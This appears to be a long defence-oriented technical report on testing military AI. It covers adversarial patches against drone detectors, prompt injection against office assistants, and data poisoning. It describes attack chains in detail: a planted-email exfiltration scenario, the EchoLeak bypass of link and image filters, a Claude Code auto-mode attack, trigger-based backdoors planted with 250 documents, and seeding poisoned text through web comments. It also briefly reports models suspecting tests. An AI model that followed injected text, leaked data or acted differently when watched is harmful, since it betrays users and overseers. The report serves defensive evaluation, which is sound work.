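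At every stage, the team should record the detection rate for the bare vehicle, for the same vehicle with a plain or random panel, and for the vehicle with the optimised pattern. The plain or random panel is needed because covering part of a vehicle can hide it even without an optimised pattern. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds, how accurately it places them and how many false alarms it gives. Their detector scored 56% on unaltered pictures, 20% with a random roof patch and 6% with an optimised one, so random colours alone caused 36 of the 50 points lost. For the four detectors that Shrestha and colleagues tested, a decal of the same size without the optimised pattern accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the attack's apparent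 success.

Engineers can use that comparison to see what to fix, but a commander will care more about the total, because an enemy who can hide a truck with a random panel doesn't need machine-learning expertise.

Attack success rate should count only cases in which the model detected the vehicle without the adversarial patch, since otherwise it includes the model's ordinary mistakes. A lower confidence score doesn't always change what the operator sees. If the drone reports every detection that scores above 0.5, it will still report a vehicle whose score a patch has lowered from 0.95 to 0.60. Du and colleagues therefore proposed two measures for field tests, the ratio of average confidence with and without the patch and the ratio of detection rates at a chosen threshold. The second is more useful to a programme office if it uses the fielded drone's threshold.

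A patch that hides a vehicle in most video frames may not break the track, the system's running estimate of where the vehicle is. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a patch hid a moving vehicle in 99% of frames, the model would still find it every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to follow it. Their figure corresponds to 30 frames a second with the failures spread evenly. Real failures probably come in runs, because if the model misses the vehicle from one angle, it is likely to miss it again in the next frame. Testers should therefore log the time to first detection, the longest gap between detections, whether the track broke, and whether the operator or command system made a different decision. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, likewise makes mission failure the main measure for the drone in DARPA's planned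 exercises.

Small tests can easily give false comfort. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent attempts, the true success rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If 21 independent attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is 13.3%. To get the limit below 1%, the team needs 299 failed attempts in a row. Neighbouring video frames are not independent attempts, so an hour of footage from one flight may contain far fewer independent attempts than frames.

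### What physical tests have found

The strongest recent result is *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), which uses patterns printed on umbrellas to attack drones that follow people. A tracking drone draws a box round its target and flies to keep the box the same size. The pattern makes the tracking model draw a smaller box inside the umbrella. The control software treats the smaller box as a more distant target, so the drone flies closer.

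Xie and colleagues flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to their software. A DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and never crashed. It came within nine metres, close enough to catch with a net gun, in 60% of flights, and within six metres in 30%. The two lighter drones, which normally follow from about two metres, crashed more often, the DJI Neo in 60% of flights and the HoverAir in 80%.

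Those percentages are rough because each comes from only ten flights. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Only one umbrella design worked on the commercial drones, and the results table for those flights has no row for a plain umbrella. The paper also reports success rates of 100% when the attackers had the tracking model's weights, but in those trials a person carried the drone along the ground to imitate flight. The commercial flights still matter because the attack changed what the aircraft did, and they are the clearest evidence that an attack built on a substitute model can work outdoors against a finished product.

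Evidence for hiding vehicles from drones is older and more mixed. Du and colleagues put poster-sized patches on three full-size cars and filmed them from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres. With roof patches, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and the place. For the white car, it fell to 20% in the shade on the street but only to 75% in the sunny car park. The table of physical tests in Woo and Lee's 2026 paper cites Du and colleagues and has the same figures, so the two papers amount to one field trial.

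Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, scaling the distances to match a drone's height. Within the simulated range of heights, the attack failed in all 21 pairs of photographs. By the formula above, the success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, so the test does not rule out the 12.1% they found in simulation. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and if each position counts as a single attempt, the limit rises to about 35%. The researchers warn against using their result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

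Their caution is welcome, because papers in this field can call a test "physical" or "real-world" even when it omits many of the conditions found in actual use. The real-world tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars. A model car may match a real car's shape and the number of pixels it fills in an image, but testing on one leaves out a moving aircraft, haze and a dirty full-size roof.

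Work on camouflage clothing has so far been done only on computers. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB institute, describes patterns that look like ordinary military camouflage and use fixed sets of printable colours. On computer-generated people, the best pattern cut a detector's average precision to 0.26, against 0.70 for a random pattern in the same colours. The patterns also worked on other versions of the same detector family. Changing the set of colours removed most of the effect, so faded dye or evening light might do the same. The researchers leave physical tests to future work.

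### Training a model to resist

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the lesson. For each batch of pictures, the training program first searches for the changes that most increase the loss, then adjusts the weights to do better on the altered pictures. In symbols, it looks for the *w* that minimises the average, over the training pictures, of

the maximum of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ, *w*), *y*) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

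When a model is retrained on pictures altered by a ten-step attack, each adjustment to the model takes roughly eleven times as much computing as normal. The model mainly learns to resist the kind of change it was trained on. If the developers trained it on faint changes across the whole picture, they still need to test it against a bright panel on a roof. Retraining can also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

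Retraining a model on altered images can work very well when developers know what the enemy will do. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots on radar, on top of vehicles in radar images. The model's mean average precision dropped from 57% to 32%, then rose to 56% after they retrained it on images with reflectors. This worked partly because the reflectors were always the same, and an enemy who can keep changing a pattern is harder to defend against.

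The same idea helps with ordinary camouflage. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Dutch research institute TNO, used image-editing models to add foliage and nets to pictures of military vehicles. They trained detectors on the edited pictures and tested them on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Mean average precision rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. It rose by only 4.4 points for multispectral covers, which image-editing models reproduce less well, and that gain required extra training of the editing model. The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, and the main difficulty was telling one vehicle type from another. The figures may therefore not hold for pictures taken by a drone from 100 metres up, but a programme could repeat the method with its own aerial pictures.

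Some defences check for suspicious behaviour instead of changing the model. Xie and colleagues tested one that raises an alarm when a tracked box does not move like a person. It caught 61% of their basic attacks, but under 3% once they designed their attack pattern to keep the box's movement plausible. A test of a defence should always include an attacker who knows how it works.

Splitting training data among several models can make each one more vulnerable to attack. Zhang and colleagues considered keeping spare models, each trained on its own share of the data, in case an enemy stole the one in use. When the data was split among three models, each scored 10–12% under a transfer attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

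DARPA launched its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop more general defences, because existing ones dealt only with specific attacks that their designers had anticipated (DARPA, 2019). GARD's most practical products for a programme office are test tools. DARPA (2021) describes two of them: Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in scenarios that researchers can vary, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that GARD helped to develop. The library covers poisoning and model extraction as well as adversarial inputs. DARPA then handed defensive tools from GARD to DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Testers can therefore start from existing code, though they still have to adapt it to their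 own cameras, vehicles and flight paths.

### What a certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee for a classifier, but only against small changes. The system makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value. It runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let *pA* be the probability of the winning answer on a noisy copy, and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. No change with a Euclidean size below

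*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

can alter which answer is the most probable. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. The guarantee works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the probabilities cannot change by more than a known amount.

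If σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Suppose a colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels changes every value beneath it by 0.5. The patch contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the size of the change is √(3,072 × 0.5²), or about 27.7, which is 43 times the certified radius. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.5 to one value in the picture but not to two. The model might still resist the patch, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

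More computing would not close the gap. The system has to estimate *pA* from a sample of noisy copies. With σ = 0.5, even if the model classified all of 100,000 copies the same way, the certified radius would be only about 1.9 at 99.9% confidence. A small drone could not process nearly that many copies of each frame. Increasing σ extends the radius, but too much noise also hides the vehicle.

Other certified methods address patches directly, often by running the model on many small or partly masked views of an image so that one patch can corrupt only a few of them. A programme office that receives any robustness certificate should ask which changes it covers and compare them with what an enemy can put on a truck. Trackers have even less protection, and Xie and colleagues know of no certified defence or adversarial training method made for them.

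### Is the threat realistic?

In the best-known sceptical study, from RAND, Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to DoD than academic research implies. They had the weights of all three models they attacked, and in digital tests their patches reduced detection to nearly zero. For the outdoor tests, they filmed a moving Jeep, with and without printed patches, from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The patches could still stop the models from locating the Jeep correctly when the drone was low, but they had no effect above about 100 feet. The team estimates that hiding objects from aircraft much farther away would require patches at least as large as football fields.

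They also argue that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective options. Netting, for example, requires no knowledge of the model and also hides a vehicle from people. The TNO results support this, since ordinary foliage and nets substantially degraded detectors trained only on uncovered vehicles. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that breaking into the software around a model is often more practical than a mathematical attack, if the attacker can reach it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks, but still recommends that the US Air Force add attacks on the AI component to its normal security tests.

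The sceptics are probably right about large reconnaissance aircraft, but their case is weaker for small drones, which may fly low enough for a patch to fill many pixels. The 100-foot limit comes from one vehicle and one camera setup, and Du and colleagues measured clear effects from 40 and 60 metres (about 130 and 200 feet). The number of pixels across the patch is a better guide than height, because a sharper camera captures more detail of the attacker's pattern from the same height. Two of RAND's three models were also not designed for desert scenes, and none had a category for Jeeps.

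RAND studied only attempts to hide something, not decoys, which could waste an operator's time or draw fire onto the wrong place. The study came out three years before *FlyTrap*, so it does not cover that paper's attack, which pulls a drone towards its target. In RAND's scenario, several kinds of sensor watch the same area and people review what the system finds. RAND recommends combining sensors and running models at several image scales, both of which make it harder for a patch to work. A cheap drone with one camera has fewer of these protections.

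Few military systems have been through such tests, which is the main weakness in the arguments on both sides. Bastian, who manages SABER, told companies in March 2025 that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. DARPA says DoD still has only a limited ability to check deployed systems for these flaws. The lack of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that military systems are safe, and successful attacks on public models are equally weak evidence that they are vulnerable, since a patch that defeats a public car detector may not work on a military one.

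One well-planned trial could answer much of the question for the reconnaissance drone. The team would fly normal missions over the same vehicles bare, under netting, with a plain panel, and with a patch optimised on the drone's actual model weights. If netting hides the vehicles as well as the patch does, the programme should first spend its money on better training images and a second sensor. If the patch does much better than the panel and the netting, the drone has a flaw that ordinary camouflage trials would miss.

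## Testing chatbots and agents for prompt injection

To fool the drone, an attacker needs a painted pattern that works on its camera at a distance and angle the attacker doesn't choose. The staff assistant is easier to reach, because anyone who can send it an email can add text to the model's input. It is also easier to test, since a team can run thousands of attacks without leaving the office. But the results are hard to interpret. One model's published attack success rates range from 0.1% to 57%, depending on the test.

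### One stream of text

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens, so nothing in the software stops it from following instructions that appear in a document. The markers that developers put around outside text are also just tokens. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. He calls a language model "inherently confusable", whereas programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy.

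A clerk might use a direct injection on the staff assistant to get at records above his clearance, while an indirect injection needs an innocent user to set it off. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) distinguishes injection, which hijacks what the model is doing, from jailbreaking, which bypasses its safety training. A jailbreaker might want instructions for making a weapon. An attacker can combine the two but often doesn't need the jailbreak, because searching files and sending mail are part of the assistant's job.

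Jailbreaks are harder to score than prompt injections because someone has to judge whether the model's answer is harmful. Lempinen and colleagues ran 25 scripted conversations against nine recent models and found all of them vulnerable to some degree, but the language model they used as a judge was right only 92% of the time. People also disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded. When a researcher reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest was general information that was already public, according to SecurityWeek. An injection test can usually avoid this dispute because a simple program can check whether a file left the system.

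### From a planted email to a leaked file

Suppose a logistics officer uses the staff assistant to keep up with email from suppliers. An attack might go like this:

1. The attacker, posing as a parts supplier, sends an email with a delivery update and some text meant for the assistant. Formatting can hide that text from human readers.
2. The officer asks for a summary of the week's supplier emails. The application fetches them all, including the attacker's, and adds them to the token sequence.
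3. If the attack works, the model's next output is a request that the officer never made, such as a search of the document store for convoy schedules.
4. The application checks whether the officer may read those schedules. She may, so it runs the search and adds the results to the sequence.
5. The model calls a tool that can carry data out. It might send an email, or open a web page whose address contains the text of a schedule, which the attacker then reads in his own server's records.
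6. The officer gets an accurate summary of her supplier emails.

Every access control worked as intended. The officer was allowed to read the schedules, and the assistant had permission to act for her. The leak happened because one system combined untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

Stealing data through an AI assistant is much harder if the assistant doesn't read untrusted text, can't search internal files, or has no way to send data out. If it reads only what the organisation's own staff have written, an outsider has nowhere to plant text. If it searches the public web but no internal files, there is little to steal. If it has no outgoing channel, an attacker can still make it mislead its user, perhaps by leaving a late shipment out of a summary, but can't make it send him internal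 files. A secret network with no internet connection removes most outgoing channels. However, captured documents and files from allies can still bring in untrusted text, and an internal message can deliver a record to someone who isn't cleared for it.

### EchoLeak

Outgoing channels are easy to overlook. Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a user's email and files and answers questions about them, much like the staff assistant. In January 2025 it could not send mail, but researchers at Aim Security still found a way to make it leak confidential data to anyone who emailed one of its users. They called the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public sources.

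The attacker worded the email like a business request to a human colleague, so it got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. The attacker also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email. When the employee who received it later asked Copilot about a related topic, the retrieval software added the email to the model's context along with internal files. Copilot's answer included a link to the attacker's server with confidential data in its URL.

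Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers made it point to an image, which the chat window loaded automatically. Microsoft had restricted which sites images could come from, but one approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker.

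Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, fixed its servers in May, and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June, the day Aim Security released its research. Customers did not need to install anything, and Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against them. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

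Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a real data leak from a product in use. That claim seems too strong, since the leak occurred only in research. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar attack on the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. The earlier attack needed the victim to click a link, so EchoLeak was new in that the victim did nothing unusual.

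Two of the three barriers that failed, the link remover and the list of approved sites, were ordinary software that Microsoft could patch. Those repairs did not stop the model from treating an email as an instruction. Reddy and Gujral also worked out, without experiments, which defences would have stopped the attack. They expect that strict limits on which addresses the chat window could contact would have prevented the final leak, but that labelling outside text would not have.

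A hosted agent can also leak data without using the victim's network. In ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the outgoing request came from the agent's servers, so the customer's security tools might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

### How researchers measure injection

AgentDojo, a test environment that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024, is one of the best-known benchmarks. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in simulated software, such as handling email or online banking, and runs 629 security tests with attacks planted in the data that the tools return. It measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacks succeed. The first measure is included because an agent could avoid these attacks by ignoring every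 document, but it would then be useless for ordinary work.

Fixed tests like this become less useful over time. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used ones. Public competitions, such as the one Dziemian and colleagues describe, supply new attacks. The security firm Gray Swan, which organises such competitions, has turned 1,804 of the entries into a benchmark, choosing attacks that worked on several models.

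Testing a defence against attacks that weren't designed to beat it reveals little about its security, even if the attacks are new. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, including automated search and human red-teaming. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

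Something similar happened in August 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent, which has an automatic mode in which software checks risky actions instead of asking the user. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then wrote a targeted attack that worked roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample. His web page blocked the obvious way of reading some files, and the model's own reasonable workarounds led it to run his code. The page never told the model to do anything harmful, so a filter that searches for hidden instructions would have found none.

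The formula used for camouflage patches would put the true success rate below about 0.4% after 720 independent failures in a row. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, so it does not cover Rehberger's attack, which was different.

### Current success rates

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) has some of the most detailed public figures on prompt injection. Claude is not on DoD's staff portal, but the figures show how much test results depend on how an attempt is defined.

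| Test | What counts as one attempt | Success without injection filters | Success with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | A ready-made attack from past competitions | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, older automated attacker | One of 200 tries per scenario by a program trained on the same scenarios | 9.3% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.1%, 18 of 40 |
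| Coding, stronger automated attacker | The same, after longer and more varied training | 56.9%, 38 of 40 | 12.8%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | One of 200 tries per scenario by an automated attacker | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | One of ten tries per scenario, with attacks developed against an older model | 2.6%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The scenario counts include every scenario in which at least one attempt succeeded. Anthropic considers the stronger coding attacker a stress test, because a real attacker would rarely know the target so well or get so many tries without being noticed. A foreign intelligence service could come closer to those conditions than most criminals, particularly if it can practise on a public version of the same model.

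In the stronger coding test, all the successful attacks were against Claude Opus 4.8, not Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has a filter meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks, and when a request triggers the filter, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, so the attacks must have worked on roughly nine in ten of those. None worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attempts. Because the results differed so much between the two models, a programme office should ask its supplier which models might answer a request, and test all of them.

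A model's score can also change when the test does. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives a July result for the Gray Swan benchmark, in which attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8%. Its results by then covered 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, and it had also changed the test to let older models answer some requests.

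OpenAI reports the share of attacks that fail. Its GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same weakness in the company's previous generation. These percentages do not show whether the attacker had one try or many, or could adapt, so they should not be compared with Anthropic's. Gray Swan's benchmark tests different companies' models against the same attacks. In the September results, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most others were between 24% and 53%.

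The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark of long office tasks is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer model. The company benefits from finding flaws, but its tasks are much closer to headquarters work than those in most tests.

### What repetition does to a small percentage

If each prompt injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Measured success rates also rise with repeated attempts, but more slowly than this formula predicts. The table compares measured and predicted rates for three Claude models, with figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Anthropic.

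| Model | One attempt | More attempts, measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 | 38% at 10, 99% at 100 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer by its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% at 15 | About 6% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks work 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker has succeeded at least once in only about 43% of all scenarios and in about 87% of the vulnerable half. A programme office therefore needs results for each scenario, because an average can hide one document type or tool that almost always fails under repeated attack.

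An attacker can make many attempts at once by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out. If each email has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63%. In practice, identical emails to identical assistants will tend to succeed or fail together. Total failure is therefore more likely than it would be with independent attempts, but an email that succeeds may compromise dozens of people on the same morning.

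### Testing the staff assistant

A programme office can build its own test from the inventory and the threat model. The team sets up a copy of the assistant with the real tools and permissions but invented records, each containing a unique string of characters. It also sets up an outside email account and a web server to receive stolen data. Testers then plant attacks in every kind of content the assistant reads, including email, shared documents and web results. If one of the strings reaches the email account or the server, the attack has worked. Testers should also check for harm that involves no leak, such as an altered record or a summary that omits information the officer needed.

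Free tools such as garak and PyRIT can supply the first round of attacks. Lempinen and colleagues warn that garak depends heavily on fixed lists and has a high margin of error, while PyRIT requires considerable skill in writing prompts. Human testers should then attack the system, with full knowledge of its defences and enough time to adapt. They have to repeat each attack, because a model can give different answers to the same input. They should record the number of tries, the result for each scenario, which safeguards were on and which model answered. Running normal staff work through the same setup shows how many useful tasks the defences block.

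The test copy needs to look real. An inbox with only three emails and a file called "secret plans" could easily give a misleading result, because the model may suspect a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, produced more statements suspecting a test than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

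### Defences and what they cost

Developers can train a model on documents that contain attacks and reward it for continuing the user's task. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that attacks its other models, partly to produce this kind of training material. The buyer benefits without extra work but cannot retrain a closed model, so it has to wait for the supplier when a new attack appears. Training has clearly helped, since attack success rates on the public benchmark have fallen with successive models, but it does not guarantee that a model will resist attacks unlike those in the training material.

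A filter inspects incoming content before the model acts on it. Filters use computing time and sometimes block harmless documents. In Anthropic's tests against the stronger coding attacker, filters cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

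Limiting what the assistant can do works even when the model follows an injected instruction. David C favours a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Once the assistant read a supplier's email, it would lose access to the convoy schedules and the mail tool. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so no wording can get around it. The rule makes the assistant less convenient, because an officer who wants to check a supplier's email against the delivery schedule needs it to read both. Reddy and Gujral suggest that the assistant should answer from internal sources by default and include outside content only when the user asks for it. Someone also has to keep the permissions narrow, which will be difficult where staff build thousands of their own agents.

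A more ambitious design prevents untrusted text from determining which actions the system takes. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich divide the work between two models. One reads only the officer's request and writes a short program, such as "fetch the supplier emails, extract the delivery dates, list the late ones". The other reads the emails and extracts the dates, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks forbidden uses, such as sending a private file to an address found in an email.

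A planted instruction can then change a date, but it cannot add a search for convoy schedules. The system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a fairly small drop in performance for a much stronger guarantee, although someone has to write the rules about which data may go where. The design works best for predictable tasks. It works poorly for requests such as "deal with whatever this email asks for", where the next step depends on the untrusted text. It also cannot detect a false date in the email.

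Human approval is the simplest defence to understand. The application shows the officer what the assistant is about to do and waits for her to agree. This takes up her time, and someone who approves 50 harmless actions a day will probably approve the 51st without reading it. Heaton reports that since mid-August 2026 Claude Code has used its automatic checks by default instead of asking for permission. Approval would not have stopped EchoLeak unless it covered loading images, which few designers would think of as an action. It is better to save approval for rare and serious steps, such as sending a file outside the organisation. The approval screen should take the recipient and attachment directly from the tool request, because the model's description may be part of the attack.

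### Can developers eliminate the flaw?

David C, who doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it. OpenAI also said in December 2025 that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon, after its own testers found a new class of attacks on its browser agent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

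Models have become much harder to attack with existing methods, but there is little sign yet that they can withstand an attacker who has time to study them, and military users have to expect such attackers. Some developers sound more hopeful. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who in July called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully", which was a fair reading of the benchmark results at the time. About five weeks later, Anthropic published the results of the stronger coding attacker, which succeeded against Opus 5 in 91% of attempts without filters and 18% with them. It succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, both with and without filters.

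David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The logistics office has the less drastic option of splitting its assistant in two. One assistant would read outside email, with no access to internal files and no way to send anything. The other would search internal files and never read anything from outside. The officer would have to carry some information between them herself, and a false delivery date could still fool her, but a supplier's email could no longer be used to reach the convoy schedules.

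## Checking data, model files and serving software for tampering

Splitting the staff assistant in two keeps a supplier's email away from the convoy schedules, but it doesn't help if someone tampered with the model before DoD installed it. The drone's image model has the same problem, because it depends on photographers, labellers, a developer and a contractor, any of whom could have changed something by accident or on purpose. A programme office has to check each stage in a different way.

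| Stage | What someone could alter | Who could do it | Check most likely to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Pictures or web pages | Anyone who can publish online | Source records and a hash of each item |
| Labels | The names attached to pictures | A labelling contractor's employee | A second person relabels a sample |
| Pretrained model | The weights | The developer, an insider, or anyone who poisoned the data | A search for triggers |
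| Fine-tuning | The examples or the weights | The company that adapts the model | Comparison with the original model |
| Stored file | The weights, or code hidden beside them | Anyone who can write to the storage | Signature and malware scan |
| Serving software | The program that runs the model | An intruder using a known flaw | Version numbers matched against CVEs |
| Retrieval database | The documents that the assistant searches | Anyone who can upload or edit a file | Edit logs and questions with known answers |

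### Collected data and labels

Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a listed site's domain lapses, an attacker can buy it and put up a different picture. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites an estimate that it would cost about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. The dataset's makers can guard against this at little expense by publishing a hash of each picture, so that developers can discard any download that doesn't match.

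Hashes don't help if a picture was misleading when it was taken. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes an example from West Point's Modern War Institute in which an enemy manipulates how its vehicles look in the images developers use for training. An army might park its trucks in the open with the same odd marking on each. A model trained on those pictures could learn to identify the trucks by the marking and miss them once it is removed.

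A dishonest labeller can do more precise damage, for example by labelling every truck that carries a certain symbol as a bus. The usual check is to have a second person relabel a random sample. If 200 of 100,000 labels are malicious, a sample of 1,000 has about an 87% chance of including at least one. But if honest labellers make mistakes 1% of the time, the sample would also contain about ten innocent errors, and the two or so malicious ones would be hard to notice among them. The office should therefore sort the errors by labeller and by what the pictures have in common. Even this fails against some attacks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers poisoned an image model without any single training picture looking suspicious.

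In May 2025, CISA and partner agencies issued guidance on protecting the data behind AI systems. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends verifying the data's provenance (where it came from and who has handled it) during collection, running quality checks, and using hashes and digital signatures to reveal later changes. A team that finds one bad batch can use provenance records to remove everything else from the same source, though the records cannot prove that a source was honest.

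### How few documents can plant a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor through data by adding training examples that always pair a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. Training adjusts the weights to fit these examples as it does any others. Because the trigger appears almost nowhere else, the rest of the data does little to undo the association.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports their work, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned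 document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents were enough for even the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and made up only 0.00016% of those models' training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

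Souly and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion weights. Frontier models are far larger, so ExecutiveGov goes beyond the evidence when it reports that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model "of any size". The backdoor they tested made models produce gibberish, which would disrupt a headquarters' work but not leak its files. They also did not test whether this backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all.

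Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to get poisoned text into training data by posting comments on public websites. They simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites. They detected comment systems on 3.4% of sampled pages, 72% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

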